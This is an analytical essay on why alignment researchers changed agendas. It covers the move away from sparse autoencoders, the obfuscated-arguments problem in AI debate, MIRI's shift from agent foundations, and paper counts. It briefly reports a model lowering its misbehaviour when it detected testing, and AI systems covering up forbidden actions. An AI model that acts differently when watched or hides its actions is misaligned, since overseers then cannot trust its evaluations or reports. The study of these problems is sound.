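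If we merge results that share an author, as with the laboratories that rejected the blood test, four results become two. Those two also overlap because both groups used Gemma models and SAEs that DeepMind had released. If they therefore share half their error, they count as about 1.3 independent groups. That estimate may be too low, since the tasks differed and Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another source.

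Two other results add a little to the case against SAEs. Apollo Research, a separate organisation, found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. In *MIB*, a later benchmark for interpretability methods, SAE features were no better than plain neurons at locating the quantities a model uses in a calculation. But Atticus Geiger worked on both *MIB* and AxBench, so the two benchmarks come from the same group of collaborators. Most of the published case against SAEs came from two such groups, one around DeepMind and one around Stanford University.

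### Who stayed and who left

Researchers did not all abandon SAEs at once after the negative results. On 27 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a method for tracing how learned features combine to produce a model's output. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations, later reproduced and extended this work. They included Nanda, the best-known person to step back from SAEs, so he continued to do some closely related research. People were still posting such work on LessWrong in November 2026. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, for example, nuppal (2026) set out to replace every component of GPT-2, a small, old language model, with relatives of SAEs.

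Some people at Anthropic did become more doubtful. Sam Marks, replying to Smith and colleagues, said he had made a similar update, partly because of his own experiments. He had helped develop an SAE method that stopped a classifier from using gender to guess people's professions from their biographies, but simply deleting the gendered words also worked well. In another project, ordinary text search was a good substitute for SAEs. Marks had never expected SAEs to be more than a rough tool, so he had little to revise, but he thought people who had hoped for enumerative safety had "a big update to make".

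On 1 December 2025, DeepMind's team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models and adopted "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and using whatever method works. They were following an example from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0% because the model detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted the pattern of activations associated with noticing tests, the rate went back up to about 8%.

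They also regretted spending 2024 judging SAEs by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations, and thought they would have learned much more by trying practical tasks from the start. But disappointment with SAEs was only part of their explanation. They also said that AI had advanced quickly and that capable models now offered safety problems researchers could study directly. This second reason is a common shock, since it would have applied to every interpretability team whether or not SAEs had worked.

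The change drew criticism from opposite sides. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to choosing research by its expected impact, arguing that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that nobody can foresee their uses. Newton, for example, could hardly have planned mechanics around its applications. Other commenters replied that most progress comes from modest, practical steps. Dan Hendrycks, who had argued against mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the outcome was foreseeable. He blamed the approach's long dominance partly on the community's reverence for Chris Olah, the researcher most closely associated with founding the field. He also thanked Nanda for explaining the move, since most people change direction quietly.

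A year later Anthropic's team made a similar change. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted from breaking models down into interpretable parts towards safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons included recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another was that newer models could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write was becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour.

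These are reasons for needing interpretability sooner, not evidence that SAEs failed. Anthropic's shift therefore looks more like a response to a common shock than a delayed reaction to DeepMind's test, although DeepMind's earlier example may have made it easier. The team had also begun to use other tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations.

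### The return to neurons

The case for SAEs depended on neurons being too tangled to interpret. Earlier work had shown SAEs losing to linear probes, but in 2026 several groups questioned this premise. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in January 2026 that neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs". Explaining what a model does therefore takes no more neurons than SAE features, and using neurons doesn't require training an SAE. Transluce, a research organisation, had posted similar findings in November 2025. Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu, who led the January paper, had also led the work on AxBench, so this case for neurons came from people who had already published against SAEs.

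In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence, which he had helped to produce. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition network in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict. It was the only such circuit they published and the only one he ever saw, and as far as he knows nobody has published another. Cammarata now thinks the network was doing nothing unusual, because no later part of it reads out that combination of neurons.

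He blames that old network's untidiness on design faults. When he trained versions with modern improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He thinks many of the apparent exceptions arose because what the neurons detect expanded during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters.

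The 90% figure comes from preliminary checks, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what one counts as a single job. One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which was summarising an article in MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, thought it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also unimpressed, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

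Cammarata's employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, had released SAEs of its own. It published the technical paper three weeks after that coverage, so a lot of the praise came before the data. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, that people can describe them concisely, and that the descriptions predict when they fire. In the model they tested, keeping only the strongest 8% or so of certain neurons raised its prediction error by just 2.9%.

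An outside group checked the claim about sparsity within weeks. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Understanding one step of a large model would still mean examining a great many neurons. inneratom-ai also plans to test the 90% estimate. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the AI companies can yet check whether any of this holds for their unpublished models.

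*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of Cammarata's case with different evidence. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John" to the output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Each fact is spread over many neurons, as critics had said, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it.

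*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to steer models and detect harmful text. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than trained classifiers at a similar task in DeepMind's test. Researchers who gave up SAEs for that reason would be inconsistent if they now adopted neurons as better detectors, though they could reasonably prefer neurons because neurons need no extra training.

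### Scoring the shift

The DeepMind team cut back its work on SAEs after its own test and three related ones, which is consistent with updating on evidence. For everyone else, the timing barely helps distinguish updating from imitation, because Smith and colleagues published their evidence and their decision in the same post. A reader who dropped SAEs in April 2025 had just learned about both the failed test and a famous team's decision to cut back. The twenty months before Anthropic announced its change were long enough for either careful checking or slow imitation.

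The best evidence that researchers changed their minds because of evidence is the reasons they gave. Smith and colleagues named results that others could replicate, obtained them before changing course, and said what might make them return, although their condition of "significant progress" is open to interpretation. Marks cited failures in his own projects, while Lindsey pointed to outside events. But all of these researchers chose to explain themselves. If Hendrycks is right that most people change direction quietly, the typical researcher who left may have had worse reasons or none.

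The case that evidence drove the change is weaker on independence, since the four results that changed DeepMind's mind came from at most two groups. The work behind the return to neurons is more independent. Its main papers came from Transluce and Stanford, from Goodfire, and from Anthropic's fellows, and they share no authors and used different methods. Shone and Dunlap published about six weeks after Cammarata's essay, so they may have been following it or have started earlier.

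Counts show no sign of a collapse in SAE research, since one review of alignment research still listed 44 outputs on sparse coding for 2025. That total covers the whole year, so checking for a decline after March would require monthly counts of new SAE projects, or monthly counts of papers adjusted for the delay between starting a project and publishing it. Papers on linear probes would be a poor control, because some researchers who left SAEs probably took up probes.

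The strongest argument that researchers responded to evidence is that those who left SAEs first had the most to lose. DeepMind's researchers had built and released a large collection of SAEs, Nanda had publicly asked for a practical success before the results came in, and their experiment contradicted their prediction. Kantamneni and colleagues had also hoped SAEs would outperform the alternatives. People who follow a crowd don't usually spend months building a test that undermines their own work, and in early 2025 the crowd was still working on SAEs.

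The strongest argument that researchers followed a leader starts with Nanda, who set the public challenge, reviewed the evidence in a talk, mentored or co-wrote two of the four negative results, and then joined in telling the field that it was over-invested in sparse autoencoders. Nanda also trained newcomers through MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, and newcomers have the least evidence of their own when they choose a topic. LessWrong's editors promoted the DeepMind post, partly because it described a change of direction as well as a negative result.

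DeepMind very probably moved away from SAEs because of the evidence. In the rest of the field, there are stronger signs of herding in the original rush towards SAEs than in the retreat from them. Researchers published many papers on SAEs before anyone had shown that SAEs beat a simple baseline on a practical task. If Cammarata is right, the belief that made SAEs seem necessary also came in good part from two people misreading one circuit. A few modest negative results can break a consensus that rests on so little evidence.

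Comparing researchers close to Nanda with researchers who had tried SAEs on practical tasks themselves could distinguish between the two explanations for the retreat. If former MATS scholars whom Nanda mentored dropped SAEs at a higher rate than scholars with other mentors who had run similar experiments, they were probably following him. If people who had run such experiments dropped SAEs at the same rate regardless of mentor, they were probably responding to their results.

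## Debate and agent foundations: what public reasons for a change reveal

When DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from SAEs, it cited experiments that anyone could repeat. Researchers on two older alignment agendas have also published their reasons for changing course. Researchers working on debate, a method of supervising AI systems, described a flaw precisely enough that others have worked on it for six years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, gave up on a research programme whose technical details it had never published.

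### Why debate might work

As AI systems take on harder work, people become less able to judge the results. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

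In their everyday example, a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can easily check Bob's claim about the express service.

Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how much work debate can save the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of her two figures must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides that half in turn, and after about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to add up a few figures and test whether that number is prime.

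Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could only check answers that come with a short proof. They called the result an analogy and said that only experiments could show whether debate works with people. In their small experiment, the judge was a simple classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it.

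### Obfuscated arguments

Bob wins the argument about primes because he can tell which half of Alice's claim is false. The proof guarantees that he can by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates on physics questions between people with ordinary abilities. Barnes and Christiano found ways to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, but there was one they could not stop.

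They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Quick tests prove that it has smaller factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater argues that it has none, because there is no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, since reliably telling which would amount to factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits that claim again, which forces another guess. If the argument has a single flaw, ten such guesses have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

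The dishonest debater can make the same accusation, that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. A judge who samples steps will find every step correct in the honest argument and almost every step correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. They didn't think this example would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But as far as they could tell, a debater could build an equally tangled argument for every physics question they had studied.

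The debater picks a claim related to the question that would have about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer were wrong, asserts it, and builds on it. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected plausible false claims from which a false answer easily follows. Nobody, including the debater, knows which claims are false.

Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the problem in theory years earlier, but Barnes and Christiano found that it came up often in real debates between people. They had no fix, and they called their earlier hope for debate "overly optimistic". Christiano reported this negative result even though he had helped invent the method and had a stake in its success. Neither treated the result as final. Filan (2021) interviewed Barnes the following April, and the two discussed how another technique could strengthen debate.

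### Revision instead of retreat

Several researchers responded to this result by staying and changing the method, so looking only for departures would miss most of the response. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules that let an honest debater with limited computing power beat a dishonest one with far more. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that people could judge, instead of focusing on one disputed part.

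*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back the zooming. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then says one of his probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%, which is too low to support her conclusion. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't show which of his figures is wrong.

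Alice can also lose under these rules with an honest, correct argument. Suppose her argument depends on a hundred independent claims all being true, and Bob gives each a 99% probability. He would then give the whole argument only about 37%, although none of his estimates is far off. The protocol therefore helps only if Alice can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts.

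The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability didn't work. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired it and became co-authors. They then wrote another paper with Brown-Cohen. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules that work for the same kind of argument and make honesty the best policy on every question, not just on average.

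Suppose Alice's claim is true if most papers in some field support it, and she says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one at random from those she says support the claim, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to such errors.

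When arguments are nested, these chances multiply. With three levels, Bob catches a lie in at least one debate in 64, so about 300 debates would expose it with 99% probability. Three levels of 99 papers each would contain 970,299 claims at the bottom, too many to check one by one. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do fundamentally better if debaters can only consult human judgement and can't exploit how it works.

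Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that people could trust only arguments short enough to check for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter. Later researchers defined "robust enough" exactly, found a way to judge such arguments, and proved that their method is close to the best possible. They accepted the limit Barnes and Christiano had described and claimed less for debate than its inventors had.

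Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented their protocol on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscation. The 2020 post was about how to tell honest but delicate arguments from dishonest ones, but the protocol rejects both. In the same discussion, Irving said experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

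Those experiments had mixed results even on simpler questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a 2022 study found debate did not make judges more accurate, while a 2023 study using the same reading-comprehension questions found that it did. The later study had longer debates, and its judges could ask questions but couldn't read the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, which found that debate helped people judge scientific questions. Weaker AI models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable improvement, and some became less accurate.

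A method's defenders can also revise it to avoid updating, by adding exceptions until no result could count against it. Some psychologists defended findings that failed to replicate by pointing to differences between the original experiment and the replication, which meant giving up very little. The debate researchers gave up something specific each time, first the ability to zoom in and then every argument that depends on delicate steps. Those concessions, along with the proof they published of what their approach can't do, are good evidence that they were updating.

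The three theoretical papers count for less as independent support for debate because Brown-Cohen is an author of all three. Under the rule for merging groups with a shared author, they come from one group. Another paper, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), argues that the theory should concentrate on what AI systems can learn, instead of only on which answers a judge could certify.

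### MIRI stops publishing

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents. Simple models of an agent place it outside its environment, like a player looking at a board. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and may have to reason about itself. MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, published an agenda on such problems in 2014. One result, *logical induction*, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. MIRI's researchers wanted to clear up confusions that they thought would stop anyone from building a safe AI system, rather than build one directly.

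In 2017 MIRI began a separate programme while continuing this work. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* attributes the decision to a changed view of the "strategic landscape", not to a mathematical result. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern AI systems, so that people could understand the resulting systems.

Outsiders could still check some of MIRI's expectations in early 2018. For MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant, who worked on agent foundations, took over forecasting how much progress MIRI would make in different research areas that year. In November, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them.

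Soares gave several reasons for keeping the research private. Explaining half-formed ideas took time that researchers could spend improving them. A better understanding of how AI works might also help people build more powerful systems, and researchers said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, but he expected research to speed up overall. He was also optimistic about the new programme, writing that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

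Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Another reason was that they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought highly capable AI might arrive. The summary in MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected".

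Some readers thought MIRI had abandoned agent foundations, but a staff member corrected them. It was MIRI's private research programme that had failed, and agent foundations researchers had published new work that same year, including Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and the world.

MIRI's larger change came in January 2024, when its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He said that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had gained some hope that governments might stop the most dangerous AI development. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave, because Soares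 and Yudkowsky doubted that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

### The mathematics or the clock

Such a statement could mean that the mathematics was going badly or that time was running out. Suppose a line of research has a constant rate *r* of producing the result it needs, and *T* years remain before the result would come too late. The chance of getting it in time is

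1 − e^(−rT).

If *r* is 5% a year and thirty years remain, the chance of success in time is 78%. It falls to 36% if only nine years remain, or if thirty years remain but *r* is 1.5%, because the formula depends only on *r* multiplied by *T*. So when someone announces that success in time has become unlikely, we learn that this product fell, but not whether *r*, *T* or both changed.

MIRI's statements give some clues. In 2020 Soares said that three years of work had yielded less than he expected, which is evidence about *r*, and that he thought little time remained, which concerns *T*. In 2024 nearly all the evidence Bourgon named was about *T* or politics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models from OpenAI, had been more impressive than some of MIRI's staff expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AI reached roughly human-level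 general ability, although one said 52. The public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

Neither the January nor the June statement mentions a theorem that turned out to be false or an approach to agent foundations that reached a dead end. Fast AI progress is a common shock, since it makes any slow line of research less likely to produce results in time. If it was the main reason, other slow agendas should have lost people too. Agent foundations should have shrunk more than they did if it had a weakness of its own.

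Outsiders can read the published mathematics and judge whether it was making progress. They can also compare the 2018 forecasts with what appeared and, eventually, the poll with events. But they can't check the private programme. MIRI published no negative result from it, so other researchers can't learn which ideas to avoid. Anyone outside MIRI who became more pessimistic about similar work in 2020 was deferring to Soares and Yudkowsky.

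### A closure without a result

An organisation can stop work on an agenda without saying anything about whether the agenda was sound. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve the alignment problem within four years. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and the company disbanded the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power (MIRI's June newsletter). Several more safety researchers left in the following months.

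None of these people reported that the team's methods had failed. But a count of papers or staff would show a sudden fall, much as if researchers had abandoned a disproved idea. OpenAI's managers may have privately doubted the research, but they didn't publish any doubts. Outsiders could learn from the closure only how the company had treated the team.

MIRI's break with its agent foundations team was also an organisational change, and it didn't stop the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he expected to continue much the same work, which colleagues inside and outside MIRI had told him would be better than switching to something else.

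### Scoring the statements

Here is how these statements score under the coding scheme for stated reasons. The last column adds what each reason was about.

| Statement | Checkable observation? | Before the move? | Reversing condition? | Subject of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano, 2020, on debate | Yes, published examples of obfuscated arguments | Yes | Yes, a class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws | The method |
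| Soares, 2018, on secrecy | No, only reports from inside MIRI | – | Partly, once ideas are clear enough to share | Speed and risk |
| MIRI, 2020, on the private programme | No, only slow progress | – | No | Progress and time |
| Bourgon, 2024, on policy | Yes, GPT-4 and the public reaction to warnings | Yes | No | Time and politics |
| MIRI, June 2024, on agent foundations | No, only rapid AI progress in general | – | No | Time |
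| Leike, 2024, in Fortune | No | – | No | Company priorities |

Bourgon's statement scores fairly well although it contains no evidence about the mathematics. A reader who looked only at the first three questions might conclude that MIRI had tested agent foundations and found it inadequate, so coders need the extra column.

The 2020 statement about the private programme scores badly, but Soares and Yudkowsky very probably changed their minds because of what they saw, not because they were following others. They gave up their own project and were just as pessimistic about the directions that were popular elsewhere, so there was no crowd for them to join. Secrecy lowers the score whether researchers are responding to evidence or following one another, so a low score for a private programme is little help in telling which happened.

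### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Admissions of failure are more believable than announcements of success because people usually have something to lose by making them. Barnes and Christiano had promoted debate, and MIRI depended on donations. But MIRI had less to lose than it might have. The 2020 post containing its admission also reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and said that MIRI would not hold a formal fundraiser that winter.

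Earlier statements can also support a later explanation. Soares predicted in 2018 that the private research wouldn't die soon, so he can't have changed his expectations afterwards to fit the outcome. In debate, the stated reason shaped what people did next. Researchers spent years on the problem that Barnes and Christiano had described, which they would hardly have done if the problem had been only a pretext for moving on.

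People often write down their reasons after making a decision, and they may choose the most respectable ones. In a 2018 post, Soares warned that he was trying to convey what he believed, "but not necessarily why". According to a footnote, the post combined material from several staff members, so it can't be a record of how one person reached a decision. Bourgon's update includes a dissent from a colleague who thought MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research. An official explanation may leave out similar disagreements when nobody insists on recording them.

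A public explanation may also leave out how the work felt. Demski wrote that his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive research. He thought secrecy slowed research by removing the feedback that public work gets, whereas Soares had expected it to speed research up. Neither man could measure the effect, but Demski described a drawback of the policy that MIRI did not mention in its official statements of 2020 and 2024.

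When someone gives several reasons for a change, readers can't tell which would have been enough alone. MIRI became less hopeful about research and more hopeful about politics, and either shift could have justified the move. Dated private forecasts would help separate the two. If MIRI's leaders had recorded every six months how likely they thought agent foundations was to succeed given unlimited time, the forecasts would show whether they had come to doubt the mathematics itself or only that it could be finished in time.

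The reasons given for changing debate deserve more trust than those given for leaving agent foundations, even if everyone involved was equally honest. Other people could look for flaws in the obfuscated arguments and design new debate rules to handle them, but they could judge MIRI's reasons only by deciding how much to trust its leaders.

### When nobody follows

Some people judge an agenda by whether anyone joins it. In a LessWrong discussion, one alignment researcher argued that if someone has tried for years to recruit others to a direction and failed, this may be because the direction isn't productive, and that promising directions should slowly gain momentum. The researcher pointed to interpretability and scalable oversight (the area that includes debate), where several groups were working and the number of researchers had grown.

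This is reasonable if the people who stay away have examined the work. But the same researcher described using personal judgement to narrow the options to a few plausible agendas, then being much more willing to defer on the final choice. If most people choose this way, an agenda may have few followers mainly because it had few the year before.

Suppose, for illustration, that people who study a research direction join it 20% of the time if it is good and 5% of the time if it is bad. Twenty people consider a direction and none of them joins. If all twenty studied it, that outcome is about 31 times as likely for a bad direction as for a good one. If only two studied it and the other eighteen stayed away because nobody had joined, the outcome is only about 1.4 times as likely for a bad direction.

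For MIRI's private programme, the ratio is close to 1 because outsiders couldn't study it. Soares had said in advance that secrecy would make recruitment harder. Agent foundations was public, but he wrote that progress there had required an unusual kind of mathematician and hires who closely shared MIRI's research taste. Even a good research direction with those requirements would have attracted few people.

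Funding also complicates the argument. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting the work, although he thought it was good that the field existed. Another commenter reported that a new network had applied for funding on behalf of several former members of MIRI and had received relatively little. Elsewhere, someone argued that MIRI's decision not to spend its own savings on agent foundations should count against the research. Funders who reason this way create a shortage of jobs because of one organisation's doubts, and that shortage can then look like independent evidence against the research.

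The argument stops being circular if it counts only people who looked closely at the work before deciding. Chen, Li and Xun examined the theory of debate closely enough to find a mistake in its main theorem, and then stayed to work on it. Their decision to stay is better evidence for debate than the decision of someone who joined because the topic was popular. A critic making the opposite case about agent foundations would need to find mathematicians who had worked through logical induction or Cartesian frames and then turned to something else, and ask them why.

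## Forum tags and paper counts in alignment

Interviewing people who left a research agenda is slow, so most studies of how alignment has changed count papers and posts instead. These counts show which topics grew, but they can make a topic seem abandoned when nobody has stopped working on it.

### Sorting papers into topics

Counting the papers on a topic requires deciding which papers belong to it. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used software to make much of that decision. They collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journal review. They also collected blogs, newsletters, transcripts and wikis, but analysed only the forum posts and arXiv papers, which covered a large part of the field in a consistent format.

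A language model, SPECTER, turned the title and abstract of each text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The team then used *k-means clustering*, which places *k* centres among the texts and shifts them to make

Σᵢ |xᵢ − cᵢ|²

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is the list for text *i*, and cᵢ is the centre nearest to it. Texts that share a nearest centre form a cluster.

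The team set the number of clusters, *k*, to 5 and named each cluster by looking at its most prolific authors and recurring words. The five were agent alignment (AI that acts in an environment), tool alignment (AI that turns an input into an output, as language models do), alignment foundations, value alignment and AI governance.

The team chose the number five themselves. Every extra cluster makes the sum smaller, so they looked for the point where adding another made little difference, and they concede that this choice is partly subjective. With six clusters, a different set of topics might have risen and fallen. They also warn that texts in the same cluster need not share a method or an agenda. For example, a text attacking debate and a text defending it use much the same words.

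A few people wrote a large share of the texts. Most researchers in the data had published fewer than five, but six had published more than 60. Stuart Armstrong alone wrote 154 of the 988 texts in the alignment foundations cluster. If he had moved to another subject, the cluster would have shrunk by 16% without anyone else changing their mind. Kirchner and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient,

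G = ΣᵢΣⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where xᵢ is now the number of texts by researcher *i*, *n* is the number of researchers and x̄ is their average output. *G* is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 if one person writes nearly everything. For five people who write 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 texts, it is 0.6. Alignment foundations had the highest value of the five clusters, so a count of its posts is an especially poor guide to how many people were working on it.

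### A decline that never happened

In Kirchner and colleagues' plot of the texts by year, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising. A historian of the field could easily have explained this as a retreat from academic publishing.

The team instead suspected that they had missed many papers, because they had started from a bibliography that other researchers compiled in 2020 and had been cautious when adding newer papers by hand. To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited. They ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept every paper that scored above 75%. With these papers included, the arXiv count rose as fast as the forum's.

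The decline was an error, but nobody knows how steep the true rise was. The classifier added 4,621 papers, more than six for every one that people had picked. In a test, it scored a random alignment paper higher than a random cited paper about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team chose the cut-off partly by looking through the results, and a different cut-off would have given a different total. A classifier that learned from older papers may also be worse at recognising new topics.

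### When a share falls and nobody leaves

LessWrong's topic tags avoid some of these problems because people apply them. Both authors and readers can tag a post, and readers vote on each tag's relevance. They can do this years after publication, so the count for a given year depends on when someone looks it up.

The site's staff compared its main tags, which include AI, rationality and "world modeling" (posts on how the world works). In 2021 no main tag covered more than 30% of posts. In April 2022 the number of AI posts jumped, and AI soon dominated the site. The number of posts on most other subjects, including rationality, stayed about the same, so rationality's share of the site fell sharply.

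The staff offered several explanations for the jump. Yudkowsky had published a bleak essay on MIRI's strategy that April and, soon afterwards, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 appeared at about the same time. Programmes that recruited and trained new alignment researchers had also begun to bring in people who posted. A leader's statements, news that affected the whole field and an influx of newcomers therefore came within a few months of each other, and a count of posts can't separate their effects.

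The staff also responded to the change by making introductory material on rationality more prominent, and they planned to rank rationality posts higher by default. Readers' votes after that date therefore depend partly on what the staff chose to show them. This affects counts that include only popular posts, which already made AI's share look larger.

A much bigger dataset has the same problem with shares. In July 2026 a LessWrong user published a table of 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, such as important papers, grants and the founding of organisations. Foundations and strategy, a group that includes agent foundations and broad thinking about humanity's future, made up 67% of the events in 2005–2013 and 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60%.

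The share of foundations and strategy events fell from 67% to 6%, but their yearly rate rose from less than one event to two. The early period contains only nine events, while the late one contains 82, leaving out grants, so the number of foundations and strategy events fell only from six to about five. The late period is also much shorter, at two and a half years instead of nine.

The rise in the rate isn't trustworthy either. The compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly and warns that the totals partly reflect that effort. Also, every entry up to 2012 is the founding of an organisation, whereas later ones include papers, laws and public statements.

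### A ninefold rise that was no rise

The same compiler counted arXiv papers by year, which gives larger numbers. One search for interpretability papers used terms for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. Another used a range of phrases specific to AI safety, with each paper counted once.

| Year | Interpretability papers | Safety papers | Interpretability as a percentage of safety |
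|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 19.7% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19.0% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14.0% |
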